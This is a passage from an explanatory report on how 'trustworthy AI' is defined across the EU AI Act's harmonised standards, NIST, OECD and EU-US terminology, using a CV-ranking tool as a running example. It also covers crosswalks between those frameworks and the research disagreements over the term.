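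The other difference is that under the Act, a national authority can overrule the provider and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whereas the OECD principles leave the company to decide whether its own accuracy is appropriate. Authorities and courts would in time define "appropriate" case by case. Providers would much rather know what it means beforehand, which is the purpose of technical standards.

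### How a standard acquires legal effect

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies then collect comments on each draft in a stage called the enquiry. After CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

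Once a standard is cited, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the law (the presumption of conformity). This shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the system breaks the law anyway. A provider that complies in some other way has to show that its system meets the law.

In its request for the standards, the European Commission explains that the presumption of conformity applies only to the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that a cited standard covers. A provider that followed a cited standard on logging would therefore be presumed to meet the logging requirements that standard covers, but not the accuracy requirements.

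By early December 2026 the Commission appears to have cited one standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to organise and check its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, has goals and definitions that don't match the Act's. EVS, the Estonian standards body, connects EN 18286 mainly with Article 17, which is outside Articles 9 to 15, so a provider could follow the standard and still not know how accurate its tool has to be.

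### The "AI trustworthiness framework"

prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", should cover the tool itself in more detail ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Its history is confusing, and older descriptions of it are now wrong.

The framework began in March 2024 as a single document. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes a set of high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular uses. According to StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard*, the document was meant to be an entry point to more detailed standards on subjects such as robustness and accuracy.

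The committee then split it in two. In the ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry by the Serbian standards institute, Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISS lists accuracy and robustness as Part 2. By March 2026, ISS had a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. There are now five parts:

| Subject | Part in 2025 | Part now | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
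| Logging | 1 | 1 | Draft, sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | Draft listed for January 2027 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | Draft published in August; German comment period closed on 7 October |
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 | Project opened on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |
| Robustness | 2 | 5 | Project opened on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |

DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency, so it helps to check both the title and the abstract. StandICT.eu has already changed the title. DIN's Part 3 is the draft on human oversight.

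The parts on accuracy and robustness, which would explain what an "appropriate" level of each is, are the furthest from completion. The committee can build on the old Part 2, on which comments closed in January 2026 according to ISS. But a provider that wants to know how accurate a ranking tool must be has no current draft to consult.

CEN's logging draft gives some idea of how specific the others may become. It requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider has to decide how traceable the system should be by answering questions about the harm it could do, such as whether that harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must ensure that the logs are kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

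A nurse whom the tool wrongly rejects can't get the job once someone else has it, so the provider would probably answer yes. It would then have to work out how long such an applicant needs to discover the error, which could be months if she first learns of it from a colleague who was hired. The draft thus replaces a vague duty with a definite question and a consequence, but it doesn't supply a number of months. Two assessors would agree that the provider must have an answer, and might still disagree about whether "six months" is a good one. (It is only a draft, and CEN warns that it may change without notice.)

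The drafts also depend on one another. The logging draft refers to three other documents for some of its requirements, and all three were unfinished when it went out for comment. One of them, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry the same month. The security draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for comment from May to July.

### Late standards and new dates

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and also the one that replaced it, whichever of two reported dates is right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from September 2025, gives August 2026, which is more plausible because the request was revised in June 2025.

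In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. If a draft did well at the enquiry, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that some committee members objected, saying this could undermine consensus.

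Their objection has some force, because citation gives these texts legal effect, and a decision about accuracy or oversight is partly a decision about whose mistakes matter. A provider could gain a legal presumption in its favour from a text with known faults that would not be fixed until a second edition. But without a standard, each provider makes these decisions alone. Later, on 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

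The delays helped to change the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, including those that analyse CVs (Euronews, 2025). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the aim was to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties began. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

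| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, section A, of the Act | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are fixed, so if the standards on accuracy and robustness aren't ready by December 2027, the provider of the ranking tool will still have to meet Article 15 and justify its own interpretation of "appropriate".

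A system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies who benefits from this grace period. Providers therefore have a reason to start selling before December 2027 and to avoid significant design changes afterwards, even ones that would improve the system.

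It also has a reason to argue that an updated tool is still the same tool. The Act has a similar rule for systems that have passed a conformity assessment, the check against the legal requirements before sale. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

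Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, shows how hard such cases can be. In one example, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system on new patients every night for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The provider insists it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the set of properties promised for it, and the degree to which it delivers them. Taken literally, this test is too strict, because a tool that became more accurate would count as a new one. But he allows for changes the provider specified in advance, which brings his test closer to the Act's.

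He advises providers to describe a system's intended purpose precisely enough to test. "Ranks job applicants" would be too vague, so the provider would have to name the kinds of job, the languages of the CVs and the length of the shortlist. An assessor could then tell whether a later version still does what the first one did.

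## Matching the terms of one list to another

One customer may ask the provider of the ranking tool for evidence on NIST's seven characteristics, while another cites the OECD principles and a third is in the EU. The lists overlap, so writing three separate sets of requirements would repeat work. The usual solution is a crosswalk, a table that matches the terms of one list to those of another and shows which evidence the provider can reuse. A crosswalk is easy to get wrong because the headings look so alike.

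### Building a crosswalk

The rows should include every property in any of the lists. If they come from only one list, the table will leave out any property missing from that list. This happened in NIST's *Crosswalk*, a January 2023 draft that compares the framework with the OECD principles, the Commission's proposed AI Act, and two US government texts. Its rows are NIST's seven characteristics, so human oversight and environmental well-being have no row. NIST also didn't grade the matches, so a loose match looks the same as a close one.

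The next step is to read the text under each heading, record where each match appears so that others can check it, and grade the match. In the table below, "full" means the list names the property in a heading and uses it in roughly the same sense as the other lists. "Partial" means the list covers the property under another heading or covers only some of it, and "absent" means no entry covers it. The OECD numbers its principles 1.1 to 1.5. The EU column uses the expert group's seven requirements because the AI Act is a set of duties, not a list of properties.

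| Property | NIST | OECD | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Full; the base for the rest | Partial; 1.4 asks that systems function appropriately | Partial; accuracy and reliability, under technical robustness |
| Robustness | Partial; under "valid and reliable" | Full; 1.4 | Full |
| Safety | Full | Full; 1.4 | Full |
| Security and resilience | Full | Full; 1.4 | Partial; under technical robustness |
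| Transparency | Full | Full; 1.3 | Full |
| Explainability | Full | Full; 1.3 | Partial; under transparency |
| Accountability | Partial; named but not defined | Full; 1.5 | Full |
| Privacy | Full | Full; 1.2 | Full |
| Data governance | Partial; advice on test sets and the origin of data | Partial; traceable datasets, 1.5 | Full |
| Fairness | Full | Full; 1.2 | Full |
| Human oversight | Partial; human intervention, under validity and safety | Partial; a safeguard in 1.2 | Full |
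| Rule of law and democratic values | Absent | Full; 1.2 | Partial; democracy, under societal well-being |
| Environmental well-being | Partial; danger to the environment, under safety | Full; 1.1 | Full |
| Benefit to society | Absent | Full; 1.1 | Full |

Several of these marks are judgement calls, and another analyst might reasonably change them. (Some well-known work doesn't fit a table like this at all. Brundage and colleagues, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), list kinds of evidence, not properties.)

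### The hard rows

Only the EU list gives human oversight its own heading. The OECD includes it among the safeguards in principle 1.2 and adds override mechanisms in 1.4. NIST mentions human intervention under validity, for cases where a system can't detect or correct its own errors, and again under safety, along with the ability to shut a system down or modify it. If the provider of the ranking tool reasonably decides that safety hardly applies to CV screening and skips that characteristic, it also skips much of NIST's advice on human intervention.

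*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares five lists, including NIST's and the EU group's, and finds human oversight in only one. That is true of the headings, but more than one list covers oversight in the text beneath them. NIST also covers it outside its characteristics. In a crosswalk to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, NIST (2023) matched an item on human agency and oversight to the Govern function.

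Validity is hard to match because the OECD has no heading for it. In its crosswalk, NIST pairs "valid and reliable" with the OECD's robustness because the OECD counts verification and validation among the phases of a system's life. But this only shows that the OECD expects developers to validate a system at some stage, not that it requires the system to pass. "Function appropriately" in principle 1.4 is a better but still partial match. A provider could argue that a tool functions appropriately if it scores every CV promptly and never crashes, even if the scores are unrelated to how well applicants would do the job.

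NIST and the OECD differ on robustness mostly in where they place it, but placement affects which tests people think of. NIST puts robustness under validity, so a team that follows it will probably try the ranking tool on unfamiliar occupations and layouts. A team that follows the OECD, which puts robustness beside security and safety, may think first of applicants who hide keywords in white text. The tool needs both kinds of test.

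All three bodies name privacy in a heading, but the EU group joined it to data governance, and lawmakers kept mainly the part about data quality when they wrote Article 10. A provider might match NIST's "privacy-enhanced" to the EU group's "privacy and data governance", and then match that to Article 10. Each match seems reasonable, but together they take the provider from protecting applicants' personal details to checking whether its training CVs are representative, which requires different evidence.

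Whether environmental well-being has a match in NIST's framework depends on how much of the framework the analyst reads. NIST's definition of safety covers danger to the environment, such as a chemical spill caused by a faulty control system, but it hardly covers the electricity that a ranking tool uses. Outside the seven characteristics, in item 2.12 of the Measure function, NIST asks organisations to assess and document a model's environmental impact and sustainability, as Newman (2023) notes in *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST might drop this item in the current revision of the framework if it reads the instruction about climate change broadly.

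A crosswalk can also imply a legal duty where there is none. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes checks for each stage of an AI system's development, some of them environmental, and matches them to the AI Act's duties. It notes that the Act sets no explicit environmental thresholds, and its crosswalk labels controls that go beyond the Act as organisational policy. The label is useful because a reader could otherwise easily conclude that the Act requires these controls.

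### NIST's draft taxonomy and the published crosswalks

Before it settled on seven characteristics, NIST considered sorting properties by how far anyone can measure them. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft from October of that year, was partly an attempt to separate characteristics from principles:

| Category | Properties | How to assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical attributes | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or security | Largely automatic measures, with thresholds written into the requirements |
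| Socio-technical attributes | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias | Human judgement, informed by measures |
| Guiding principles | Fairness, accountability, transparency | No measure that is consistent across domains; standards depend on the society |

Safety is in the middle category because people have to decide how much is enough. NIST's example is medical devices, for which the US regulator convenes expert panels to set the standard.

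The provider could have used the draft to separate the properties it could test with a script from those that needed a decision first. But the categories overlap. The draft classes accuracy as technical, yet the ranking tool's accuracy depends on whose ratings are treated as true. NIST dropped the separation in the 2023 framework, which describes all the characteristics as socio-technical and lists fairness alongside reliability.

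NIST also matched the draft to the OECD and EU lists, but had to split three of the EU group's seven requirements between categories. For example, "non-discrimination" went into the middle category, while "diversity and fairness" went into the bottom one. NIST left out one of the five OECD principles, the one on sustainable development and well-being, so only the EU appeared to be concerned with the environment.

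NIST's web page *Crosswalk Documents* now lists about a dozen crosswalks between its framework and other texts, including guidelines from Japan and Korea. Some come from NIST and others from companies, standards bodies and foreign governments. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply that either text fully covers the other. It requires each crosswalk to reflect the NIST framework accurately, but doesn't require the same for the other text.

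These documents also go out of date. An early crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk, used the standard's final draft, and a revised crosswalk replaced it in August 2025. For the AI Act, the list appears to include only the 2023 crosswalk to the proposal, which is of little use to a provider that must comply with the Act as adopted.

Matched items can differ in what they cover, as in the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST lists as Microsoft's. Under NIST's item GOVERN 1.6, an organisation should keep an inventory of its AI systems. The crosswalk pairs this item with five ISO clauses on resources, such as data, tools and staff. A provider could document all the data and staff behind the ranking tool and still have no list of the other AI systems it runs.

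The crosswalk with Singapore has a more ambitious purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other, which should reduce companies' costs. In it, NIST matches GOVERN 1, a broad item on having policies and procedures in place, to entries under nine of Singapore's headings, from transparency to fairness. Having those policies and procedures is therefore at most a start on meeting the criteria under any of the nine headings.

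### The EU–US terminology

The EU and the United States tried to agree on the definitions themselves. In a roadmap of December 2022, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (2022), a forum for officials from both sides, named nine terms that needed compatible definitions: trustworthy, risk, harm, risk threshold, bias, robustness, safety, interpretability and security. The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in May 2023. For most of its 65 terms, the experts took a definition from a source on each side and then wrote or chose a final one:

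| Term | Definition from the EU side | Definition from the US side | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents from machine learning | Under defined conditions, no danger to life, health, property or the environment | The US side's |
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even on inputs unlike those in training and testing | First estimates are close to later ones | The EU side's |
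| Robustness | Technical robustness, plus attention to the social setting | The system keeps its level of performance in a variety of circumstances | Both, combined |
| Trustworthy AI | Lawful, ethical and robust | NIST's seven characteristics | Both, one after the other |

The two sides agree on safety and reliability, where one accepted the other's definition. For "trustworthy AI", the central term, the experts only joined the two definitions end to end. The result leaves unclear how the three EU components relate to the seven US characteristics, and whether a system that is lawful, ethical and robust but hard to explain would count as trustworthy.

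The first edition defines five of the nine terms in the roadmap. The experts put "risk" and "harm" on a list of 41 pending terms because lawmakers or other official bodies were still working on them. "Risk threshold" and "interpretability" are neither defined nor pending, while "validation" is on both lists. The edition also has no entry for fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy or human oversight, which cover much of what a rejected applicant would care about.

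The second edition, published in April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24 after a public call for comments drew 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the original terms, and the experts of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. That is weak evidence, particularly since the call was open for only four weeks. The experts also set aside comments on pending terms, and neither "risk" nor "harm" is among the new entries.

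The two editions define harmful bias differently. The first defines it as "systematic and repeatable errors" that create unfair outcomes. The second defines bias as a system's differential treatment of different groups, which is harmful if it has negative impacts. Suppose the ranking tool reproduces past recruiters' choices perfectly, including their preference for men. A provider could argue that the tool makes no errors and so has no harmful bias under the first edition, but that argument fails under the second. Anyone who cites the terminology in a crosswalk should therefore name the edition.

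### Longer lists and unified ones

Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, expanded NIST's seven characteristics into a taxonomy of 150 properties of trustworthiness, published in January 2023 after a year's work with AI researchers and other experts. It links each property to the stages of a system's life where it is likely to matter most, and to the items in NIST's four functions that help with it. Newman explains that NIST hadn't spelled out how the characteristics relate to the rest of its framework. Someone working on accessibility, for instance, can look up that property in the taxonomy and find which NIST items to read.

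The longer list also includes properties that a short one omits or makes less obvious. Newman's, for example, includes the ability to opt out, which she says is less explicit in the NIST framework. For the ranking tool, that might mean letting applicants ask for a human evaluation from the start. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' survey valued that option about as much as a meaningful explanation, so a provider working only from NIST's headings could miss something its applicants want.

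The main drawback of a longer list is the extra work. Grading the 14 rows above against three lists takes 42 judgements, whereas 150 rows would take 450, many of them about near-synonyms. A longer list also makes it harder to say which of two systems is better, because each is likely to do better on some properties. Steinle compared language models on two sets of published test results, one covering six properties and the other eight. Removing every model that another model matched or beat on every property, and beat on at least one, never eliminated more than half of the candidates. Adding properties doesn't make any of them testable either, since each still needs a measure and a threshold. A long list is probably most useful as a check for omissions, after which the provider can keep the properties that matter for its tool.

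Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, instead tries to unite ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act in a single structure. He argues that ordinary crosswalks are incomplete and sometimes misleading, because matching terms cannot remove the differences between the three texts. They differ in legal force, and an organisation can be certified only against ISO/IEC 42001. The Act applies to particular systems and the companies responsible for them, NIST's framework to the process of managing risk, and the ISO/IEC standard to the organisation. They also treat risk differently. Recruitment tools are high-risk under the Act because recruitment is on a list, whereas an organisation following NIST would assess the risk in context and might find it low.

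Dhiman compares the texts on five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, what controls they require and what evidence they produce. He then groups the controls into eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight, and links each control to its sources and to the evidence for it. For fairness, the chain would run from the principle of non-discrimination, through a company policy and a method for measuring bias, to Article 10 and a documented evaluation. If the legal assessment of risk differs from the organisation's own, the organisation records both, so that a low internal score can't override a legal duty.

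This is better than a table of matching headings because anyone can follow a link and challenge it. But none of the eight domains is named for fairness, privacy or the environment, and the table of domains leaves out three of NIST's seven characteristics ("explainable and interpretable", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair"). A provider that worked through the domains one by one would have to remember to fit its fairness test under one of them, presumably data governance. The scheme is also untested in practice, as Dhiman acknowledges.

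### Errors to look for

The word "reliable" has different meanings in different documents. Under NIST's framework, the ranking tool is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time. Under the EU–US terminology, it is reliable if it behaves as expected on CVs unlike any it has seen, which is close to what NIST calls robustness. Under NIST's 2021 draft, it is reliable if its scores barely move when the CV changes slightly. A tool could pass one of these tests and fail the other two, so a contract that requires "reliability" needs to define it.

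Different words can also have the same meaning. NIST treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as the same thing, so a crosswalk that gives them separate rows will count one test twice. More recently, US federal agencies have switched from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions are unchanged for now, so a new contract and an old one may describe the same kind of system in different terms. The switch also gives one term two meanings. A federal buyer might now call a CV-ranking tool super intelligence, but AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

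The most serious error is to treat matching headings as proof of compliance. Suppose the provider has tested its shortlists for differences between men and women, using its own measure and threshold, and records the result under NIST's "fair". A crosswalk matches that characteristic to Article 10, so the provider tells its EU customers that it complies. But Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for bias, and a test of shortlists doesn't show that it has done so. Dhiman likewise calls it a "category error" to treat ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence of compliance with the Act, because the certificate covers how the organisation is managed, not whether a particular tool meets the legal requirements. Before reusing a piece of evidence, the provider should check it against the exact wording of the duty.

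## Why there is no agreed definition, and how to choose a working one

How much agreement there is about trustworthy AI depends on whether one compares names, definitions or measures. Researchers who compare official documents keep finding much the same terms in them. Yet writers on the subject often remark that nobody has agreed what trustworthy AI is. *Keep Trusting*, for example, says a consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy is "still missing", which it calls understandable because the discussion is fairly recent.

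### How far governments agree

Early surveys of AI principles found considerable overlap. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines and found five principles in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, doing no harm, responsibility, and privacy. None of the five appeared in all 84. A year later Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard sorted the contents of 36 documents into eight themes and found that newer documents tended to cover all eight.

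Both surveys predate the NIST framework and the AI Act, and there are now many more lists. *Exploring trustworthy artificial intelligence and its stakeholders* (Hussain, Koutsikouri and Ljungberg) reports that the monitoring organisation AlgorithmWatch had collected 167 guidelines when it stopped accepting new ones in April 2024. The G20's list has five principles, China's eight and UNESCO's ten. The differences in length are poor evidence of disagreement, because one body often lists as a single principle what another lists as two.

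In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared the terms related to trustworthiness in ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms appeared in documents from all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The definitions differed, but the researchers thought the countries could reconcile them.

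The choice of countries made agreement likely. The selection started from close allies of the United States, and all five countries adhere to the OECD Recommendation. The sample doesn't include China or any EU member state.

Even among these allies, the same term can involve quite different duties. Australia, Japan, the UK and the US all define fairness partly as avoiding discrimination. Canada's documents rely instead on procedural fairness, which includes an impartial decision-maker, a chance to be heard and reasons for the decision. Suppose a government department used the ranking tool and shortlisted men and women at equal rates, but never gave rejected applicants a reason. Its defence would be reasonable under the Japanese wording but poor under the Canadian. Every country except Japan also expects the people affected to receive an explanation, and the UK's guidance adds that they should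 be able to discuss the decision with "a competent human being".

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, found the same six terms in the same five countries but was more pessimistic. It judged that the definitions differ enough to affect whether countries can share technology and make their systems work together. The two conclusions are compatible, because diplomats may be able to sign a common text even when their countries' definitions differ too much for one product to satisfy them all.

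### How researchers use the terms

Toney-Wails and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for terms drawn mainly from the NIST framework, and found 322,209 papers that used at least one. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and only 276 mentioned accountability, which is among the most common terms in the policy documents.

The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term, and found that many papers used the term in a sense policymakers don't intend. Nearly two-thirds of the abstracts on bias referred to technical parts of a model, such as "inductive bias", the built-in assumptions that let it generalise from examples. About a third of the papers on reliability concerned the use of AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine, so the figure of 14,812 overstates the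 amount of work on reliable AI. But the neglect of accountability looks real, because most of the papers that mentioned it discussed the concept or its importance, whereas papers on the other terms usually proposed or tested a method. Some definitions also conflict directly, as with Amazon's definitions of explainability and interpretability, which are almost the opposite of NIST's.

Researchers don't agree on what trustworthiness means either. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on AI ethics, and found seven conceptions of it. Some researchers base trustworthiness on transparency, and others on demonstrated reliability, even if nobody can see how the system works. The rest focus on audits and compliance, ethics, institutions and society, people's tendency to treat AI as human, or established definitions such as ISO's. People using different conceptions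 can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. For example, a ranking tool that counts matching phrases is transparent but may choose badly, while an opaque one may be reliable.

Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and reliability in only three, which is nearly the reverse of their order in AI research as a whole. This isn't very surprising, since the "T" in FAccT stands for transparency. Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit verification or validation in 34 of the papers. About a third of the 43 were normative, and an argument about what trustworthiness ought to mean contains no measurement to validate. Excluding all of those still leaves around 20 empirical papers in which the researchers measured something without checking that it was trustworthiness.

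People who build systems seem to agree more readily on a definition than on how to meet it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence who use generative AI to write software or build it into their products. The practitioners largely converged on one definition: a trustworthy system performs its intended task every time, without any unintended behaviour. But they had four different ways of establishing that a system meets it, which would look roughly like this for the ranking tool:

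| Approach | General method | For the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Measure outcomes in use and correct what goes wrong | Track how well the people hired perform |
| Engineering | Split the system into parts and test them in stages | Test the CV reader, then the scoring, then both together |
| Statistical | Accept varying outputs within a margin of error | Let scores differ by a few points between runs |
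| Containment | Treat the AI as untrusted and restrict what it can do | Let the tool sort CVs but not reject anyone |

The operational approach works poorly without feedback, and the employer gets none about the 380 applicants it doesn't interview. The practitioners' thresholds differ as much as their methods. An architect of driver-assistance systems aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, but admits that the field lacks the methods to show that a system meets that target. A defence practitioner said that success is "no longer digital, on or off", and would let an AI agent try 100 times until its answer fell within the margin of error.

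Agreement is therefore strong on names, patchy on definitions and very limited on measures and thresholds. The practitioners could agree on a definition partly because it doesn't specify what a system is supposed to do.

### Why the definitions differ

Some of the confusion arises because people use "trustworthiness" to mean either a quality of the system or a person's perception of it. Mehrotra and colleagues found that some researchers measure it with questionnaires or by how often people agree with the AI, while others use the system's error rates. In the CV-screening experiment, the biased recommendations would have scored very well on agreement. But this doesn't explain why the official lists differ, because NIST, the OECD and the EU's experts all apply the word to AI systems.

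Some critics object to calling AI systems trustworthy at all. The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no feelings towards the people who depend on it and nobody can hold it responsible. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, has argued that people should hold the organisations behind AI accountable and not treat the software as something to trust. This is useful advice for a rejected job applicant, who should take her complaint to the employer or the system's provider.

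Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, defend a wider use of the word. They point out that a hospital may be reliable because its procedures are comprehensive and up to date, yet patients may still doubt that its staff care about them. Trusting a hospital must then mean more than thinking it reliable. The example fits institutions better than software because it depends on whether staff care. The dispute hardly affects the lists, though. If NIST replaced "trustworthy" with "reliable" throughout its framework, someone would still have to decide how large a gap between men and women is unfair.

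The texts' different purposes explain more of the disagreement. NIST wrote its list to help organisations manage risk, the OECD wanted dozens of governments to adhere to one text, and EU lawmakers were setting conditions for selling products. Diplomats can leave "fairness" vague to reach agreement, but a judge eventually has to decide what it means. However, bodies with similar purposes also disagree. CSET notes that the AI ethics frameworks of the US Department of Energy and Department of Defense are not well aligned.

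Definitions also differ because people disagree about values. Hussain and colleagues trace "trustworthy AI" back to "trustworthy computing", which Bill Gates made a priority at Microsoft in a 2002 memo. Microsoft based trustworthy computing on security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. For AI, later writers added properties such as fairness and explainability, which depend much more on what people think they owe one another. For example, two people can disagree about whether a shortlist of 8 women and 12 men is fair because one thinks the employer should correct for past disadvantage and the other thinks it should ignore sex altogether.

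Autonomy raises similar disputes. Australia, Canada and Japan all call for human intervention when AI causes harm, but Toney-Wails and colleagues note that the three countries do not say whether a person should approve every action or only watch and step in. For the ranking tool, a person would have to read 400 CVs to approve every action, but only 20 to watch and step in.

Disagreement about values can't be the only reason there is no agreed definition, because few people dispute the value of reliability, yet official documents define it in at least three ways. Such disagreement also doesn't always prevent a decision. For example, expert panels set safety standards for medical devices without first agreeing on how much a life is worth.

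Finally, definitions change with politics. The United States and other OECD members added misinformation and the environment to their principles. About a year later, the White House told NIST to drop misinformation and climate change, in an instruction that AGORA archives. A change of government, rather than any discovery about AI, explains the reversal. The name of the technology has also become political. Giella reports that in early December 2026 President Trump called "super intelligence" a "much more accurate term", while some federal agencies were still using "AI".

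Politics seems to affect the peripheral terms on the lists more than the core ones. The two US documents in the five-country comparison date from 2020, during Trump's first term, and fairness and privacy were already among the terms the US shared with its allies.

### One principle, many national rules

*AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) examines how governments turn the fourth OECD principle, which covers these three properties, into rules. It compares requirements such as testing, data security, prohibitions, and registration or licensing, and finds a "patchwork" across countries. Even governments that impose the same type of requirement differ in the details.

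For China, they examined regulations on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media). For the United States, they used the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an executive order and the NIST framework. The Blueprint and the framework are voluntary, and Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so a provider that had planned around the US texts would have had to check them again within months.

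Different rules can have the same aim, since a licence and a test can both be used to keep unsafe systems off the market. Giardini and colleagues matched the rules to the principle themselves, and because China isn't an OECD member, its regulations may resemble the principle without deriving from it. Either way, one government might accept a file of test results while another wanted to register the system first, and a provider couldn't work out either requirement from the principle.

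### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

EU lawmakers started from the expert group's broad definition, under which trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the lawmakers then replaced it with a much narrower one, in effect treating a system as trustworthy once somebody had judged its risks acceptable. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, with public services in mind. The proposal banned AI practices with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and presented the conformity assessment as a way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

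Laux and colleagues object that the developer, which wants to sell the system, usually makes that judgement, and that the proposal defined no role for the people subject to the system's decisions. They don't expect outside assessors alone to solve the problem, because developers would choose and pay them. They also object to judging a system before sale as if trustworthiness were a fixed attribute. In their view, organisations establish trustworthiness over time through repeated controls, communication and accountability.

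The objection about who judges also applies outside public services. The provider of the ranking tool might decide that wrongly rejecting 30% of qualified applicants is acceptable, because its customers never see those applicants and don't complain. The applicants would probably disagree, since wrongful rejections mattered most to the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' survey.

Part of the criticism is now out of date, because the final Act gives applicants a role by entitling them to notice and sometimes to an explanation. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. This duty was already in the proposal, so the assessment was never meant to be the last check.

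Ho and Caals suggest a more general reply. They interpret the Act as a system of governance in which the level of risk determines which "proxies of trustworthiness" apply, and providers, deployers and public bodies divide the work of checking. On this interpretation, acceptable risk is a proxy for trustworthiness, not its definition. A law needs such proxies because an authority eventually has to decide whether a company may sell its product. But a proxy can be misleading, and Ho and Caals expect the standard ones to be inadequate for systems still in supervised or real-world trials.

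The final Act kept the language that Laux and colleagues criticised. *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, written after the Act became law, quotes its aim to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and Article 9 still refers to "acceptable" risks. Their criticism seems right about the word "trustworthy", but less so about the Act itself. A provider that has complied with Article 9 can truthfully say it has judged its tool's remaining risks acceptable. But if it calls the tool trustworthy for that reason alone, it hasn't said to whom those risks are acceptable.

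### Choosing a definition for the ranking tool

The provider doesn't have to resolve these disputes, because it needs a definition for only one kind of tool. It could adopt the binding text or the broadest list available, or build its own list from the harms the tool could cause.

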